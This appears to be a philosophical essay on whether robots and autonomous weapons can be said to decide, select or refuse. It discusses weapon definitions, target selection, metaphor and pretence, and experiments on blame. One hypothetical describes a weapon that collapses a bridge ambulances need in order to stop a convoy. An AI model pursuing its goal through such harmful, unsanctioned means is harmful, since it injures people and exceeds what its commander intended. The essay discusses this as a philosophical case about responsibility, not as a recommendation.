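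The comparison may not hold for a weapon far more inventive than any dog. Suppose a commander orders one to stop an enemy convoy, and it does so by collapsing a bridge that ambulances need. She had tested it thoroughly, and nothing suggested that it would do this. It would be odd to call the collapse an accident, as we would if a stray shell had caused it, because the weapon brought the bridge down to stop the convoy. A soldier who had done the same could explain himself and take the blame, but the weapon can't. The commander may still be at fault for giving such a resourceful weapon such a simple order. If she isn't, the case comes closer to a real responsibility gap than either Köhler or Robillard allows, because the weapon pursued its goal well.

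The dilemma only partly answers the objection about reasons. Purves and his co-authors could compare the weapon to a soldier who has no moral feelings. He decides whom to shoot, but it is far from obvious that someone who can't grasp moral reasons is fully responsible for ignoring them, so this description of him is at least coherent. But if it is wrong to give such a man a rifle, the wrongdoer is whoever gave it to him. Robillard therefore seems right that we should look to people when we assign blame, though this doesn't show that the weapon decides nothing. Even a commander who accepts all the blame will have to explain to the inquiry why the weapon fired at the tank in the playground and not at the working one behind it.

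## Does strict denial make some robots impossible to discuss?

A witness at the inquiry into the playground strike may have trouble describing it if she accepts strict denial. She can't say that the weapon chose the wrong tank, because in her view weapons don't choose anything. Nor can she say that the commander chose it, because the commander didn't know it was there. This suggests an argument against strict denial, which one could reconstruct in these steps:

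- Some robots differ from ordinary machines because they choose or refuse things without a person being involved.
- Strict denial does not let anyone say that a robot chooses or refuses something.
- No other words pick out the same robots.
- So anyone who keeps to strict denial can't tell these robots apart from ordinary machines, or ask whether people should build or ban them.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) come close to this argument in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They warn that people who think AI systems cannot possibly have agency will never accurately recognise when they are giving up their own agency to those systems. Their claim is about what such people will fail to notice, whereas the reconstructed argument is that such people lack the words.

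### Denying a sentence and banning it

Strict denial combines the claim that robots don't decide or act with a rule against speaking as if they do. Only the rule restricts what people can say. An astronomer who knows that the sun doesn't travel round the earth can still talk about the time of sunrise. Similarly, the witness can believe that no weapon chooses anything and still say that this one chose the wrong tank, and everyone at the inquiry will know which event she means.

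Someone who only denies that robots decide can therefore ignore the argument. It is a problem for people who also want to stop the rest of us from using the words, because they need to offer replacements. Alexis Fritz and co-authors recognise this when they call for separate words for what people do and what computers cause. Whether such words would be adequate replacements depends on what we use "choose" and "refuse" to convey.

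### One verb in three definitions

Autonomous weapons are a good test because governments have spent more than ten years trying to define them. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the United States has kept nearly the same definition since 2012. It covers a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. The current policy, Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, dropped the word "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as a person.

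The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect people in armed conflicts, uses the same verbs. Its 2026 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention. A UN group of government experts has also been drafting a definition. Its June 2026 draft, quoted in Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operating it.

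The three definitions share the word "select", which means choose, but they cover different weapons. The ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) excludes mines by name, and most of the UN group also excludes them. If "select" were enough to identify these weapons, people who use the word should at least agree on whether a mine selects its target. The shared word is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that people can't identify autonomous weapons without saying that they choose.

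The other verbs have caused trouble too. The UN group dropped "identify" from its draft in May 2025 and put it back in December. Sari finds five senses of the word in the group's discussions, ranging from a sensor detecting that something is there to a legal judgement that it is a lawful target. A bill in the US Congress covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets. Because of the "or", the bill taken literally would cover a missile that only homes in on a target a pilot picked.

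Some of this disagreement is about policy. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a guide from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observes that each proposed definition serves some concerns and leaves out others. Neutral language wouldn't remove this disagreement. But the disagreement still means that people need to explain the agency words before they can use them to sort weapons, so we should look at those explanations.

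### Saying what no person decided

A defender of strict denial can reply that we can identify the weapons we mean by what people did not decide, without saying what the weapon decided. A definition that Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz proposed in 2015 nearly does this. As quoted by Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, it covers weapons meant to "select and engage targets" that no person has specifically decided to attack. Without the words "select and", the definition would still describe weapons that attack targets no person specifically decided to attack, and it would leave open whether the weapon decided anything.

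The ICRC explains that in such an attack, someone activates the weapon, and its sensors then measure properties such as heat, movement, shape and weight. The weapon applies force when the readings fit a general profile of a target, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The ICRC uses the word "select", but readers don't need that word once they have this explanation.

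A sceptic can follow this approach, as Suchman's own paper shows. Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, holds that human autonomy means directing oneself in conditions that no rule fully specifies, and that machine autonomy is different because designers have to specify the conditions. Suchman warns against evocative terms that suggest an ability without describing it. "Sense, think and act", for example, could describe a factory robot in surroundings built to suit its sensors, or a machine facing an enemy who is trying to fool it. Yet Suchman still identifies the weapons at issue as those in which the identification and selection of human targets, and the start of the violence, are "under machine control" in a way that rules out deliberate and accountable human intervention.

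Diplomats have drawn the line in a similar place. The June 2026 draft excludes a system from its definition when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack determine the specific target or group of targets. Delegates discussed this exclusion on 1 September, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Israel's delegate said the essential question was who determines the target. Norway's delegate said a weapon sent against one vehicle with a known number plate, or against a convoy of tanks on a particular road, would fall outside the definition, but one sent against three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield would fall within it, even if the operator had picked out all three.

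One can dispute Norway's reading, since the operator in the last example seems to have made all the choices. But that dispute is about how much people have to settle in advance, and the delegates could have it without agreeing on whether a weapon decides anything. They may well have it again, because countries agreed in November to spend two more years developing an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

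### Selection in stages

The neutral description is still too broad, because a mine also kills people nobody decided to kill. To separate mines from more sophisticated weapons, the description has to include more about what happens after activation. Sari supplies much of this by arguing that selecting a target is a process rather than a single choice.

In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, political leaders first approve the kinds of target that forces may consider. Staff then find and describe candidates, check the intelligence, and establish whether each would be a lawful target. Commanders rank the candidates and approve a list. Just before the attack, someone confirms that the object in view is the one on the list. Each stage leaves fewer candidates. In principle a machine could carry out any of these stages, but Sari says that no existing system carries out all of them and that present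 weapons take over only some of the last ones.

One of Sari's examples is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles an area looking for radars. Before launch, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, load a library of their signals, and set how closely a signal must match. In the air, the weapon compares the signals it picks up with the library and dives onto the source of a matching signal. The weapon breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting.

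Sari's other example starts from the SPICE-250, a guided munition that, according to its manufacturer, learns what a type of target looks like and compares this with what its sensor picks up. Sari imagines sending such a weapon to search for several types of target in unknown positions. If it finds more than one, it ranks them. The table describes these weapons, and two simpler ones for comparison, without attributing choice to any of them.

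| Weapon | What people settle beforehand | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a known radar | Which radar to destroy | The missile steers towards that radar |
| Anti-tank mine | Where it lies and how much weight sets it off | Anything heavy enough sets it off |
| Harpy | The area, the library of signals and the quality of match | Signals that match the library make it dive onto their source |
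| Weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 | The types of target, the certainty required and how to rank them | Software scores objects by learned features, ranks those that qualify and steers the weapon to one |

The neutral descriptions distinguish all four weapons and avoid a problem with the verb "select". Sari says that mines don't select because they typically apply no discriminating criteria and make no comparative choice. But an anti-tank mine usually explodes under a lorry and not under a hiker, which is a crude way of discriminating. We could argue for a long time about whether the mine selects its target, but there is little to argue about if we say that it has one threshold and stays where it is, while the Harpy searches an area and compares signals with a library.

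The differences have legal consequences. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. Sari divides this duty into collecting information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one they classified. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of Sari's article, points out that someone can know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether a sensor has found a launcher or an ice-cream van. An officer who fires a missile at a known radar can do all four things before the launch, but an officer who launches a Harpy can't do the last, because at that point there is no particular radar to confirm.

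The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and can't delegate this to a machine, so before activating a weapon, commanders have to assess every strike it might make. Sari objects that the final confirmation can only happen after activation. If a person had to perform it, no weapon that finds its own targets would be lawful, and the ICRC doesn't accept that conclusion.

Someone who thinks machines never confirm anything can still take part in the dispute between Sari and the ICRC, and she doesn't have to side with the ICRC. She can ask whether officers have done everything feasible if they rely on a computed match that nobody checks. This is the question on which Sari and the ICRC disagree, addressed to the people who have the duty. She can answer it either way, since people can rely on a device without supposing that it has concluded anything, as they do with smoke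 alarms.

Even Sari writes that an autonomous weapon "makes choices about individual objects", but immediately lists these choices, such as searching an area and classifying, ranking and tracking what turns up. "Choices" is a convenient heading for the list, and Sari could have described the weapon without it.

### Knowing why it fired

Sparrow places weapons on a spectrum from landmines, which "decide" when to explode (the quotation marks are Sparrow's), to human beings and, in theory, machines with human-level intelligence. The interesting weapons are somewhere in the middle. If autonomous weapons are just sophisticated landmines, it is hard to see why they cause so much concern, and if a weapon must have human capacities to count as autonomous, there is nothing to worry about yet.

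This middle still exists under strict denial, which implies that nothing short of the far end decides. Things can be alike in one respect and very different in others. Neither a bicycle nor an aeroplane is alive, for example, but they are easy to tell apart.

Sparrow defines an autonomous weapon as one that can be given the task of identifying possible targets and choosing which to attack, without human oversight. It must also be complex enough that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why. This second condition is meant to exclude simple automatic systems, such as the Phalanx gun that warships use against incoming missiles. It picks out weapons whose behaviour we would struggle to explain without taking the intentional stance and guessing at what Sparrow calls "its" "reasons". The clearest example would be a weapon much of whose behaviour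 comes from machine learning.

The important words in this clause are "and why". Nobody who lays a mine knows whom it will kill, so uncertainty about the target is not unusual. But after a mine explodes, we know that it killed this person, and not the one in front of her, because she stepped on it. We also know why a Harpy attacked one radar and not another. Suppose, though, that a weapon with a trained network lets nine lorries pass and attacks the tenth, and nobody can say what was different about the tenth. Someone who avoids agency words can truthfully say that the tenth lorry scored above the threshold, but this would be true of any lorry the weapon attacked, so it explains very little.

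Agency words don't explain much more. We could say that the weapon took the lorry for a rocket launcher, but this won't help us predict the next attack until we know what makes the weapon take things for rocket launchers. Engineers can look for the cause by showing the weapon altered pictures of the lorry. If the score drops when they remove the pipes from the roof, they have found a reason for the attack, and they can report it without mentioning what the weapon thought.

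Agency words are more useful when a weapon can pursue an end in different ways. Take the weapon that destroyed a bridge ambulances needed after its commander ordered it to stop a convoy. An investigator who is told "It destroyed the bridge to stop the convoy" can infer that the weapon would have left the bridge alone if the convoy had taken another road, and that it might have blocked a tunnel instead. An account of every calculation would also be accurate, but it would be too long for her to read.

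She could take a middle course and say that the software estimates how each available action would affect the convoy, and that the weapon carries out the one with the best estimate. This description is short enough to use, supports the same predictions, and distinguishes the event from a stray shell hitting the bridge. So the defender of strict denial can discuss even this weapon.

But her description now contains alternatives, estimates of where they lead, and behaviour that depends on comparing them. This is roughly what defenders of the functional account mean by deciding, so they will say that she has described a decision and is only refusing to call it one. To answer them, she has to say what else deciding requires, such as original intentionality or having something at stake. The argument that strict denial makes some robots impossible to discuss can't settle whether deciding requires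 anything more, because she was able to describe the weapon.

### Robots that refuse and cars that crash

In a demonstration by the roboticists Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, a person tells a small humanoid robot near the edge of a table to walk forward. The robot replies that this would be unsafe and stays where it is. When the person promises to catch it, the robot walks. Its program checks, among other things, whether the robot can carry out an instruction, whether the speaker is entitled to give it, and whether obeying would break a norm.

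Saying that this robot "refused" distinguishes it from one that stays put because its battery is flat, but so does saying that the program tested the instruction, predicted a fall and blocked the movement, and that new information then changed the result. The longer description also distinguishes the robot from an overloaded lift that won't move, because the lift has only one test and no promise will change its result. People say that lifts refuse to move, too, so the word on its own doesn't pick out robots like the one on the table.

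Refusals matter more when somebody has a real interest in being obeyed. If a patient at home asks a care robot for a third dose of painkillers and it doesn't bring them, we might ask whether a robot may refuse a patient. More neutrally, we could ask when designers should let a care robot block a patient's instructions, and who should be able to override it. I don't think this dispute should be left to the robot and the patient, since the limit probably came from a doctor. If the robot instead learned the limit from other patients' records, we can say that no doctor set it, and the patient may have more cause for complaint.

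The neutral version takes longer to say. A nurse phoning the pharmacist will say the robot is refusing to hand over the tablets, and she should, because she needs an answer quickly and the pharmacist will understand her.

With weapons, the longer version can be worth the time. Sari discusses programming a weapon to break off an attack as soon as it detects a risk to civilians, so that it never has to weigh their lives against a military advantage. An advertiser could say that such a weapon refuses to endanger civilians, which suggests that it has a conscience. If the advertiser said instead that the weapon breaks off when its sensors register civilians nearby, a buyer would know to ask how often the sensors miss them.

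Agency words can also hide differences in why robots behave as they do. Imagine two self-driving cars on different roads, each behind a lorry that drops its load too close for the car to stop. The only way round would endanger a cyclist. Each car stays in its lane and hits the load, and its passenger is badly hurt. The first car's engineers had written a rule that it must never leave its lane in an emergency. The second car had no such rule, but its software calculated a lower expected loss for staying in the lane.

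"The car chose to protect the cyclist" describes both crashes equally well, but it hides a difference that matters to the passenger's lawyer. Engineers had settled the outcome of the first crash years earlier, whereas in the second they had settled only how the software should compare losses. People who ask whom a car should choose to hit can instead ask how engineers should design cars to behave when every option is likely to hurt someone. They lose nothing by rewording the question, and it becomes clearer who has to answer it.

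### Giving up a decision that no machine makes

Chan and colleagues' warning survives all this, because they are worried about what people notice, and someone can have the right words and never think to use them. They describe four characteristics that give a system more agency:

- *underspecification*, or how far it can reach a goal without people specifying how
- *directness of impact*, or how far it affects the world without a person in between
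- *goal-directedness*, or how far it behaves as if built to achieve a measurable objective
- *long-term planning*, or how far it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predictions over a long period

With a search engine, the user still has to pick out papers and write the review. A system that produces a literature review from a topic alone has more agency, since the user no longer says which papers matter. Chan and colleagues say they use the word "agency" deliberately, to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They also insist that attributing agency to a system does not shift moral responsibility away from people. They agree with critics that talk of AI agency can hide human labour and choices, but conclude that this is a reason to examine machine agency carefully rather than dismiss it.

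They go too far in claiming that people who rule out machine agency will *never* accurately recognise what they are giving up. Two friends who toss a coin to choose a restaurant know that they have given up the choice, without believing that the coin chooses. A sceptic can also use all four characteristics. She can work out how much a hospital has left unspecified, and how many of the system's outputs reach patients before anyone looks at them, without believing that the system is an agent in any sense.

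Nobody decided that the weapon should attack the tank in the playground, and a sceptic has to be willing to say so. Sceptics are prone to conclude instead that because the weapon decided nothing, some person decided everything. Robillard comes close to this in holding that if the weapon doesn't genuinely decide, people have made the decisions. A sceptic who attributes every result to a person's decision can no longer distinguish a missile aimed at a known tank from a weapon sent out to look for tanks, and the argument that strict denial makes some robots impossible to discuss then succeeds against her.

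She also has to let other people use "select" in a weak sense. In June 2026, after the Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets, an official said that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The official presumably meant to contrast them with systems that do. But if no machine literally selects anything, the part about selecting is true of every weapon ever made, including the Harpy, and so offers no reassurance.

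The same reading would defeat a treaty banning weapons that select human targets. A manufacturer could argue that the ban doesn't apply to its product because the product merely matches sensor readings to a profile. The drafters could prevent this by defining "select" as the ICRC does, in terms of sensors and target profiles. A sceptic who wants such weapons banned should welcome that definition, even though it means writing into law that a weapon selects its targets.

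## Is "the robot decided" literal, metaphorical or a kind of pretence?

Treaty drafters can define "select", but people who say that a car decided to brake rarely explain what they mean by "decided", and they may mean different things. An engineer may be reporting the result of a calculation, a journalist may be using a figure of speech, and a father may be playing make-believe with his child. One way to tell these uses apart is to ask what else each speaker would say, such as that the car could have decided to drive on, or that it should apologise for the jolt.

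### A verb that already covers machines

On the simplest account, "the robot decided" is literal, because "decide" applies to machines or has come to. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, expected people to talk freely of machines thinking because both "the use of words" and "general educated opinion" would change.

People might come to agree that "machines think" because their opinion of machines has changed, and the new opinion may be wrong. They might also agree because the use of words has changed, in which case the sentence can become true without anybody having found out anything about machines. A poll of how many people agree can't distinguish these changes, so Turing could consistently make his prediction and still refuse to settle the matter by a poll.

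*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, by the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), proposes a standard that doesn't depend on how most people talk. It holds that we may ascribe a belief or a want to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. By this standard, a simple thermostat can have three beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. It has no beliefs about other matters, such as who won the battle of Waterloo. It also doesn't understand the concept "too cold", since those words come from our language.

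When it was too hot upstairs in his house, McCarthy wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. In fact, a controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water but "couldn't" because a valve was stuck. Each description would lead a plumber to check a different part of the system.

McCarthy remarks that it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars, although they are more complex than thermostats. That was true in 1979, when nothing in a car kept track of what was on the road. The invented car that brakes for a plastic bag does keep track, since it assigns a probability of 0.1 to the object being a pedestrian. "The car thought there might be someone in the road" therefore seems to meet McCarthy's condition. "Decided" is a harder case. When we say that a driver decided, we mean that she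 had alternatives and that something in her settled the matter. We also suggest that she could tell us why, and that she cared how things turned out. The car had alternatives and something in it settled the matter, but the other two implications don't apply to it.

The philosopher Carrie Figdor thinks we shouldn't take the human case as the standard for psychological verbs. Biologists report in peer-reviewed papers that neurons prefer certain inputs and that fruit flies decide. In *On the proper domain of psychological predicates*, Figdor (2014) argues that we should take such reports literally unless we find a reason not to, and that the verbs refer to the same capacities in flies as in people. She compares psychological verbs with "pirouette" and "rotate". "Pirouette" describes what ballet dancers do, so "the earth pirouetted around the sun" is a metaphor, but "rotate" is more general and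 applies literally to both planets and dancers. If psychological verbs were reserved for human beings, they should behave like "pirouette": people would rarely apply them to anything else, and would hear them as figurative when they did. Figdor argues that the linguistic evidence shows that they don't behave this way. On this view "decide" would be a general verb like "rotate", and "agonise over" would be closer to "pirouette".

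Linguists have a rough test for whether a word has one meaning or two: they apply it to two subjects at once. "The dancer and the planet both rotated" is an ordinary sentence, but "the river and the patient both had wide mouths" is a pun. "The driver and the emergency system both decided to brake" sounds more like the first sentence. This is some evidence that "decided" has a single general meaning, though a listener might be taking the whole sentence loosely.

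Figdor writes mainly about living things and leaves the case of artificial systems open. Her 2018 book defends literal readings only in "regimented scientific contexts", according to New Books Network's *Carrie Figdor, "Pieces of Mind"*, so her view would apply more readily to an engineer's incident report than to a passenger's remark. She also doesn't claim to know whether neurons predict anything, or what predicting consists in, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Pieces of Mind*. If she is right, we can't dismiss "the car decided to brake" as obviously figurative, but we still have to find out whether it is true.

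Figdor's strongest opponents agree that the biologists are speaking literally, but think that their words refer to something different when the subject isn't human. She discusses this view in *The Technical View, and Summing Up*. *What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020) similarly argues that most such uses extend older senses of the words, which may only ever have described behaviour. "Decide" would then have a second meaning, and words often acquire new meanings through metaphor.

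### False as stated, true in what it conveys

If a woman says that her brother is a bulldozer, what she says is false. Her listeners know that she knows this, so they look for a resemblance she might have in mind, such as that he ignores objections, which may well be true. Someone who answers "No, he has no engine" has missed the point. A listener who disagrees with what she conveyed could answer "No, he always listens."

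"The car decided to brake" can work in the same way. Taken as a metaphor, it is literally false, like Searle's remark about the thirsty lawn, but it conveys that the car's software compared some options and that the brakes came on as a result. A passenger who says "No, I pressed the pedal" is denying what the metaphor conveys. If a philosopher objects that cars can't decide anything, the speaker will probably say "You know what I mean", and her readiness to back down is the best evidence that she was speaking metaphorically. An engineer who answers the same objection with "Yes, it did, and here is the log" was not speaking metaphorically.

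A metaphor can die, meaning that the figurative use becomes literal. Presumably someone once compared the end of a river to a mouth, but children now learn the phrase without thinking of faces, and anyone who denies that rivers have mouths is wrong. The word has acquired a second literal meaning, without most of the implications of the first, such as having teeth. "Computer" has also changed its meaning. Turing's paper describes a "human computer", a person who does calculations by following fixed rules, but people now use the word for a machine without supposing that the machine is a person.

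If "decide" has acquired a second meaning, then "the car decided to brake" is true and means little more than that the car computed its options and carried out the one with the best score. On Figdor's view, by contrast, the driver and the car do the same thing when they decide. If she is right, we could learn something about deciding in general by studying how machines and flies do it. If the word has two meanings, we would learn little if anything about human decisions from such research.

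The metaphor doesn't seem to be quite dead, however. A dead metaphor, such as a computer "mouse", no longer brings its original meaning to mind. But a headline saying that a car decided to hit a cyclist makes people angry with the car, as if it had been callous, so the human meaning of "decided" still affects how they understand it.

### Playing along

Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, argue that people treat robots with names, faces and voices as depictions of agents, much as they treat puppets or actors. Someone in front of Michelangelo's *David* can truthfully say that it is marble from Carrara, that it is a statue, or that it is David preparing to kill Goliath. With a robot, people likewise distinguish the machine (the *base*), the machine seen as a likeness of something (the *prop*), and the *character* it depicts. They can play along with the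 character without forgetting that they are dealing with a machine. When the ventriloquist Edgar Bergen had his dummy invite his daughter Candice to go dancing, she accepted, though she knew her father was working the dummy.

The theory explains how people can change their attitude to a robot within seconds. In Denmark, a robot served a woman a glass of water and said "Cheers!" in English. She raised her glass and answered, then leaned over and spoke to her companions in Danish, which would have been rude in front of a real waiter. The theory also explains answers that seem to conflict. Ninety children and teenagers spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60 per cent said it had feelings, and 89 per cent said a person could sell it. If Clark and Fischer are right, the first answer is about the character and the second is about the machine.

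"The robot decided" would then be true in the way that "Hamlet killed Polonius" is true. It describes what happens in the story, and nobody thinks it really happened. The best evidence for this reading is that speakers start and stop pretending as it suits them. A father may say that the car got a fright and decided to stop, then call the garage about the brakes. But Clark and Fischer are writing about robots designed to interact with people. Nobody designed a car's braking system to depict a driver, so most talk about self-driving cars is probably not pretence of this kind.

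Several commentaries published with the article doubt that people are pretending even with social robots. Alexander Eng, Yam Kai Chi and Kurt Gray conclude from an experiment that people treat robots as real agents. Participants had to switch off a robotic cat, knowing that this would wipe its memory. The cat pleaded with them, and some apologised to it. But people can apologise as part of a game, just as visitors to a haunted house scream at an actor dressed as a werewolf.

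Jonas Blatter and Eva Weber-Guskar find better evidence in the fact that soldiers have risked their lives to save robots, whereas fear at the cinema doesn't make people run out of the building. Blatter and Weber-Guskar suggest that people may distinguish the machine from the character in their thoughts but not in their feelings.

Frank Förster, Frank Broz and Mark Neerincx report a case in which a man seems to have treated a robot as an agent against his intentions. He was teaching a childlike robot the names of shapes, and had decided to use mostly single words because he thought they would suit its learning algorithm. After he praised it with "well done", the robot began saying "done", and he found himself explaining that he says "well done" and the robot doesn't. He had chosen to treat it as a machine, so it would be odd to say he was pretending it was an agent.

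Ori Friedman and Arber Tasimi point out that much of the evidence fits another explanation. People also buy and sell dogs, and owners pay for the damage their dogs do, but nobody thinks a dog is a depiction. The children who said that Robovie had feelings and was for sale may have thought it was a real but limited agent. If so, "Robovie decided to shake my hand" would be a sincere statement, whether or not it is true.

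### Neither tool nor full agent

The pretence account also fails to explain some of what robots do. As Clark and Fischer point out, when a man and a robot kick a ball to each other, the ball and the kicking are real. The car's braking is also real, and can hurt a passenger's neck.

In a 2017 paper on varieties of "as if", the philosopher Johanna Seibt argues against treating our dealings with robots as fiction. An interaction consists of several processes, and a robot may carry out each one fully or simulate it in one of five ways, which Seibt calls approximating, displaying, mimicking, imitating and replicating. With six possibilities for each process, an interaction made up of four processes allows 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations on the robot's side. For example, a car might stop at a crossing and light up a "go ahead" sign for a pedestrian. It really does stop, and it does something like noticing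 her, but it only displays courtesy. The description "The car behaved as if it had decided to let her cross" is too vague, because it doesn't specify which of these things were simulated.

Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, also look for something between using a tool and dealing with a full agent. They start by rejecting Davidson's view that nobody can have just one belief. On his view, someone who intends to pour a cup of coffee has to know that coffee is a liquid and that liquids can be poured. A car with only a few isolated states resembling beliefs therefore doesn't believe anything, and so can't act on a belief. Strasser and Wilby reply that such a sharp division would rule out infants gradually becoming adults who act for reasons.

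Strasser and Wilby then argue that neither Dennett's design stance nor his intentional stance suits some artificial systems. The design stance misses the rational pattern in how these systems behave within a limited domain. The intentional stance attributes too much to them, because it doesn't work outside that domain and may lead people to regard the machine as a moral agent. They therefore propose an *AI-stance*, which allows a machine to contribute to a joint action as a minimal agent while its human partner has richer abilities and more responsibility.

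This may not require a new stance. Strasser and Wilby acknowledge that Dennett doesn't infer moral agency from the intentional stance, and someone could take that stance only towards a car's driving. Their proposal is probably most useful as a warning not to expect everything of a machine that we expect of a person. They defend it only for machines that take part in social interactions with people. It may suit a car that slows down and waits while a pedestrian waves it on, but not one that brakes for a bag on an empty road.

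### What follows if the car decided to brake?

The table applies each account to the invented car. It lists a second literal meaning separately from a general verb.

| Account | What the sentence says | Could the car have decided otherwise? | Is the car to blame if it was wrong to brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general verb | The car did what drivers and perhaps flies do when they decide | Yes, if deciding always involves real alternatives | Not from this alone, since flies aren't to blame |
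| Second literal meaning | The car executed its best-scoring option | Yes, in that other figures would have given another result | No |
| Live metaphor | Something false, which conveys that the software compared options | Only if the speaker meant to convey this too | No |
| Pretence | The character decided | In the story, yes | In the story, perhaps |
| Intermediate category | The car settled the matter as a minimal agent | Yes, within its domain | No, people carry the moral responsibility |

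McCarthy gives the most exact account of how a machine could have done otherwise. He calls an output a *deliberate action* if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. An action is *free*, relative to a theory of the machine's beliefs, if replacing "I should do X now" with "I shouldn't do X now" would have prevented it. To apply these definitions, we need a model in which we can change one item and keep the rest fixed. McCarthy gives the example of two ski instructors who disagree about whether a pupil would have stayed upright if he had bent his knees. They can settle this by watching a film, because they share a theory of skiing and don't have to imagine a whole alternative world.

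Two engineers can settle the same kind of question about the car by lowering the probability it assigns to a pedestrian and leaving both penalties unchanged. The car doesn't brake when that probability is below 0.004, so it is true that it would have driven on if it had been surer that the object was a bag.

When people say that a driver could have decided otherwise, they often make the stronger claim that she could have done so in exactly the same circumstances. The car couldn't, because it brakes every time it gets these figures. A random element would change this. Turing mentions that people sometimes ascribe free will to a computer with such an element, but he says he wouldn't use the phrase himself. It is disputed whether humans have the stronger ability either, so the car's lack of it doesn't show that the car decided only in a figurative sense.

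Blaming a machine requires much more than being able to say that it "decided". McCarthy holds that we can judge a machine morally only if we can say such things as "It believed the action would harm someone", and if the machine has beliefs about other people's welfare. It may also have to belong to some kind of society. No machine of 1979 met these conditions, and he doubted that anyone should build one that did. The invented car has a figure of 1,000 for hitting a pedestrian, but calling this a belief about her welfare is a stretch, since the car has no information about what being hit would do to her.

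People who are pretending can blame a character while holding somebody else responsible. Clark and Fischer expect a pupil whose robot tutor makes mistakes to blame the tutor but hold the school or the manufacturer responsible. In another commentary, Matija Franklin and colleagues object that people do assign some responsibility to robots themselves, especially when neither the user nor the programmer could have predicted what the robot would do. This is how people respond, though it may be unfair.

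A manufacturer may also encourage the pretence and then refuse responsibility for it. Nyholm and colleagues (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, describe an imaginary care robot that is presented as able to look after an elderly woman but gives her bad advice about what to wear. She falls ill, and when her family complains, the company points to small print saying customers use the robot at their own risk. On any of the four accounts, the family can still say the robot decided she didn't need a coat, but they will have to argue with the company about who should have checked the robot's advice.

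## Does describing robots as agents change what people believe and whom they blame?

The family may well say that the robot decided she didn't need a coat, and the company may be glad if they do, since people who blame the robot might not blame the company. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* raises the same worry about policy, and points out that some legislation already describes tools that "make" consequential decisions. People also worry that anyone who hears a robot described as an agent will expect too much of it. Researchers have tested both worries, mostly by having people read a short story about a machine and rate who was responsible. These experiments show that people readily blame machines, but give much weaker evidence that the choice of words makes a difference.

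### Do people mean it when they say a robot knows something?

Someone who agrees that a robot "knew" about a danger may not think that robots really know things. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) side with researchers who hold that people can explain a machine's behavior by attributing beliefs to it, even if they would say, when asked, that it has none.

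That seems right about how people talk, but it leaves "attributing a belief" ambiguous. Ordinarily, attributing a belief to a robot means thinking that the robot has it. But someone who says that the robot thinks a block is a toy horse may be speaking figuratively or playing along, and would tick the same box on a questionnaire either way.

People may explain a robot's behaviour by attributing mental states to it, yet deny that it has a mind when asked directly. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) describes a study in which people attributed mental states to robots and humans equally when the two behaved alike. But when the experimenter asked whether the robot had a mind, about 60 per cent said no.

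Predictions are a better test than either, because someone who is only using a figure of speech has no reason to predict anything unusual. *Children's Developing Beliefs About Agency and Free Will* (Flanagan and Kushnir, 2022) describes an experiment that tested the predictions of adults and of children aged five to seven. Participants heard about a robot that always played science games because somebody had programmed it to, or about a child who always played them because he liked them. They then predicted what would happen if the science game was broken. The children expected the robot to play a different game, against its programming, and the adults didn't. In another version, the robot's playmate cried whenever she had to play science games. Adults expected the human child, but not the robot, to take this into account, while half of the children thought the robot would switch games.

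Some of these children apparently believed that the robot could do something it wasn't programmed to do. Such beliefs change with age. Children between three and six tend to say that robots can feel hunger and pain, while those between seven and fifteen deny it. Adults generally don't think robots have free will, but Flanagan and Kushnir note that adults treat a robot more like a person when it does something unexpected or when they have to answer quickly.

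Stuart and Kneer tested whether adults mean such attributions literally. In their story, Jarvis manages the potato fields of a farming company, Shill & Co., and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting firm or a robot that "can make its own decisions". Jarvis either knows about the pollution or doesn't, and the people nearby either fall seriously ill or escape harm because it rains a lot. Each of 513 people in the United States read one of the twelve versions online and gave ratings from 1 to 7.

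Participants ascribed knowledge to the robot about as readily as to the employee and the firm. They then rated four phrasings: Jarvis knew, Jarvis "knew" in quotation marks, Jarvis had information, and Jarvis was aware. If they had meant the robot's knowledge figuratively, they should have preferred the quotation marks or "had information" more for the robot than for the employee or the firm. They did not, and Stuart and Kneer conclude that people really attribute knowledge to robots.

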